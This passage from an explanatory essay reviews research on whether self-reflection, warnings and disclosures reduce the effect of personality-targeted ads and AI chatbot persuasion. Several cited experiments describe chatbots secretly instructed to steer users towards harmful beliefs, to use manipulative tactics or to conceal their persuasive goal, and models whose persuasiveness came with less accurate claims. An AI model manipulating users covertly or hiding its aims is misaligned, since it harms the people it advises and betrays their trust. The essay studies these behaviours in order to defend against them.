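The popup's estimated effects look less trivial as shares of the advantage, at 12%, 22% and 37%. A rough pooling of the three studies, treating them as independent, gives a reduction of about 0.04 points, or a quarter of the advantage, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 0.08. The warnings probably reduced the advantage a little. The title's claim that they failed to eliminate it is well supported, but the claim that they had no meaningful impact is not.

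The design may also have hidden some of the effect. Participants knew that popups would appear on some but not all targeted ads, so a warning on one ad could have made them suspicious of the next. That would lower the ratings of the unmarked ads and shrink the measured difference. A pilot study with 565 people avoided this by showing popups to only one of two groups. It also found a small reduction, but it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for.

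Someone might ignore such a warning because "tailored to appeal to you" could sound like a recommendation. The participants also knew that the personality data came from surveys they had taken on the same platform, which is less objectionable than covert profiling. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite an experiment in which ads became less effective once people learned that the advertiser had used information taken from outside the platform or inferred without their input. A warning that disclosed such practices might work better than one about writing style.

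The popup studies didn't test the self-reflection exercise, so they can't show that it fails. A popup warning comes from someone else, and people may dismiss it or fail to see how it applies to them. Someone who has noticed for herself that an ad plays on her extraversion understands how the advertiser is trying to influence her, and might discount the ad more. But she might also conclude that the product suits her. The popup studies do undermine the assumption that people who know about the targeting will automatically resist it.

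Persuasiveness ratings also do not measure behaviour. Carrella and colleagues defend them with a study of anti-vaping ads, in which the ads that people found more persuasive later made them less susceptible to vaping. Critics reply that a link between a person's ratings and later behaviour does not prove that ratings can identify the more effective of two messages. Behavioural measures can also give different results. In the Facebook beauty campaign, matching ads led to more purchases but no more clicks. Carrella and colleagues note that a warning could likewise leave ratings almost unchanged and still make people less willing to share an ad.

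They also proposed testing popups together with boosting. Since then, no one appears to have published such a test, or any study that measures whether the self-reflection exercise reduces the targeting advantage.

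## Whether the exercise could help against AI persuasion

Designers wrote the ten beauty ads by hand, which made it expensive to tailor an ad to more than a couple of personality types. Language models have largely removed that cost. In 2024 *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* described a possible "manipulation machine" that would infer people's personalities from what they read, then write ads to suit them, with no human involved. Two of its four studies found that political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. The other two showed that software could write and check such ads automatically.

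In Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters' Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, members of the team describe asking ChatGPT to rewrite public health messages, which Facebook classes as political ads, for people high or low in openness to experience. One original called for vaccines to be available to everyone and urged readers to tell Boris Johnson to act. The version for open people began "Experience the extraordinary and join the global movement". The version for less open people recommended "the traditional approach" and told readers to protect their families. The original had not mentioned families, so ChatGPT had changed the argument as well as the tone. Participants found the versions that matched their level of openness more persuasive.

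Matching ads to people had a modest effect. Tom Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, replotted the data and found that matching mattered far less than which ad people saw, and that who was reading the ad mattered most. He concludes that campaigns should look for ads that persuade everyone instead of fine-tuning them for small groups. The advantage from targeting was also modest in the later popup studies.

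Stafford's comparison is fair, but it doesn't make matching useless. A campaign can't choose how persuadable its readers are, and once it has found its best ad, it can still use a model to tailor that ad to them.

### Is targeting what makes AI persuasive?

The exercise would mostly not help against AI persuasion, according to the largest experiments on the question. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

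The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that came with personal data such as age and political party, or used a second model, trained on the same kind of data, to pick the most promising reply. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

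| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, open-source models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using GPT-4o with newer instead of older post-training | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |

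Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from large amounts of text, varied a lot in its benefit. For commercial models, the researchers' own persuasion training added little more than personalisation did. The instruction to use facts worked more consistently, raising the average shift in opinion from 8.3 to 10.6 points. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

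These results don't rule out a larger effect from tailoring to personality, because none of the three methods did that. Every model could also adapt to what people typed, so the 0.43 points measure the value of having personal data in advance. Some of the benefit of conversation may come from that adaptation.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring. They ran two experiments in the United States, with 1,862 and 1,819 participants, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 wrote either a generic message or one tailored to the participant, or held one of two kinds of conversation. All four approaches shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more,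 so they could have missed the small gain from personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The findings on conversation are harder to reconcile. Conversation had a 3-point advantage in the British study, and the American experiments should have detected an advantage that large. They may not have found one because they covered more divisive topics or used an older model.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how people respond to ads online. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written ads on Meta's platforms in Britain that promoted a newspaper article. The ads targeted men, women, young adults and older adults separately, and the study compared a general ad with three personalised versions that changed the language, the themes or the details it emphasised. Personalisation did not significantly increase likes, shares, comments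 or saves, and some versions reduced them in some groups. When older adults judged which ad would appeal to their peers, they favoured the one version that had significantly reduced engagement.

This was a small test, with one article and a budget of €20 a day per ad for three days. Meta's algorithm also chose who saw each ad, which raises the same doubt as in the beauty campaign. The researchers found that personalised wording alone could shift delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%, so an ad can reach people it suits even if the advertiser never selected them.

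Age and gender are cruder targeting criteria than personality, and most of this evidence comes from two countries. *AI meets politics* (2026) compares AI-generated messages targeted by political orientation, age and personality across 15 countries. The comparison matters for the self-reflection exercise because a campaign that can persuade people as well by targeting age or political orientation doesn't need to infer anyone's personality.

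Even if tailoring wins over only one extra person in a thousand, ten million messages would win over 10,000 more people, which is enough to decide some elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuaded people better than standard campaign ads, which gives campaigns a reason to use them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are already experimenting with AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters.

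However, AI lowers the cost of writing ads but not the cost of ad space, and it can't make people give ads their attention. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that leading models now out-persuade expert humans in studies but finds no evidence of similar effects in the real world.

### What the exercise needs in order to work

The exercise helps people compare a message with something they have just learned about themselves. This works only if the sender uses a trait people have thought about, the match is visible in the wording, and the message stays the same while people judge it. The 2021 experiments, with their fixed and fairly obvious ads for extraverts and introverts, met all three conditions.

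**A static AI-written ad** can meet the same conditions. Someone who had just answered questions about openness might well notice that an ad praising "the traditional approach" was aimed at people like her. However, she would have no contrasting ads to compare it with, and an advertiser could make the targeting harder to notice by asking the model for subtler wording. Detecting such ads is probably the exercise's most promising use against AI, but no one appears to have tested this.

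A message tailored to several traits at once is harder to recognise than one tailored to a single trait. If each of the Big Five traits is scored as high or low, there are 32 possible profiles, and a model can write 32 versions almost as easily as two. A reader would have to complete a questionnaire covering all five traits, remember the five results and look in the same few sentences for signs of each trait, which could be as small as a single adjective.

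A chatbot adapts its messages during a conversation, so the user has no fixed message to classify. It can drop an argument that she resists and try another, and most of its influence may not depend on her personality. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, while personalisation added 0.43 points. An exercise that eliminated the entire effect of personalisation would therefore leave about 96% of such a shift in place, assuming that personality is no more useful to a chatbot than the data the researchers gave it. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and knowing that she is an extravert does not help a user check any of them.

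### Does noticing the influence help?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The software assigned the chatbot a ranking to argue for, regardless of the participant's own view. For half of the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to their job, age, income and values. For an independently chosen half, it matched its way of talking to their personality, for instance by using emojis and exclamation marks with extraverts.

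Tailored arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking also rose, from 0.98 to 1.48 on a measure with a maximum of 4, though not every change was in that direction. Participants who received tailored arguments clearly noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39 in the other half. They also said that the chatbot had influenced them more, but they didn't trust it any less. Matching the chatbot's style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on the rankings.

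In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking high financial risks. About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked the replies that used manipulative tactics, and these participants could click to see the exact phrase, how the tactic might work on them and what hidden incentive it might serve.

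Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people noticed or learned | The arguments drew on their circumstances | The chatbot used manipulative tactics and had a hidden goal |
| How they found out | By themselves | From notices and labels during the conversation |
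| Did the researchers randomise awareness? | No | Yes |
| What the chatbot argued for | One of several reasonable rankings | A harmful belief |

The stock experiment shows that people can notice tailoring and still move towards the advice, but it is weak evidence that noticing makes no difference, because awareness was not randomised. Everyone who received tailored arguments had the chance to notice the tailoring, so there was no comparison group that got the same arguments without noticing. Awareness may have reduced the arguments' effect. Participants also rated the chatbot's influence after making their second ranking, when those who had just changed their minds had an obvious reason to say that it had influenced them.

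The investors also had little reason to resist the advice, since none of the rankings was wrong and advice that takes account of someone's income and age may be better. The participants in the other study, however, learned that the chatbot was working against them. Some of them may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist, which would exaggerate the benefit.

A third experiment suggests that people are harder to persuade when they know the sender's purpose, even if that purpose isn't harmful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its persuasive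 goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label probably didn't help because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not what the chatbot is trying to achieve.

Even a general warning can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a political conversation with a chatbot that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60). Adding to the general warning which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference.

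Warnings may work less well when the chatbot is correcting a false belief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of about half the effect. It would make sense for warnings to work better on disputed policies, because a user who knows that the chatbot is selecting its evidence has good reason to wonder what it left out. If a conspiracy theory is false, the omitted evidence is less likely to support it.

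The chatbot warnings also did much better than the political-ad popups, which barely reduced the targeting advantage. One likely reason is that people already know an ad is meant to persuade them but may take a chatbot for a neutral adviser. The studies also measured different things, since a chatbot warning can succeed by making people more sceptical of everything the chatbot says, while the popups had to reduce the extra appeal of matching ads.

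The self-reflection exercise teaches people about themselves, while the successful chatbot interventions told them about the chatbot. The chatbot in the study by Smith and colleagues didn't personalise its arguments, so people who had completed the exercise would have had no tailoring to detect. But the study's disclosures of the chatbot's tactics would be hard to provide in everyday use, because they relied on the chatbot's own record of which tactic it planned to use. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A general warning is more practical because, like the exercise, it needs no cooperation from the company that runs the chatbot.

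Hidden persuasion may also be less effective than these short experiments suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

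Better detection would have prevented very little persuasion in the covert group, and in the open conversation the attempt to persuade wasn't hidden, so there was nothing to detect. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument. Covert persuasion might work better on subjects that people bring up every day, such as what to buy. If the company behind a popular chatbot tried covert persuasion on all its users, even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election.
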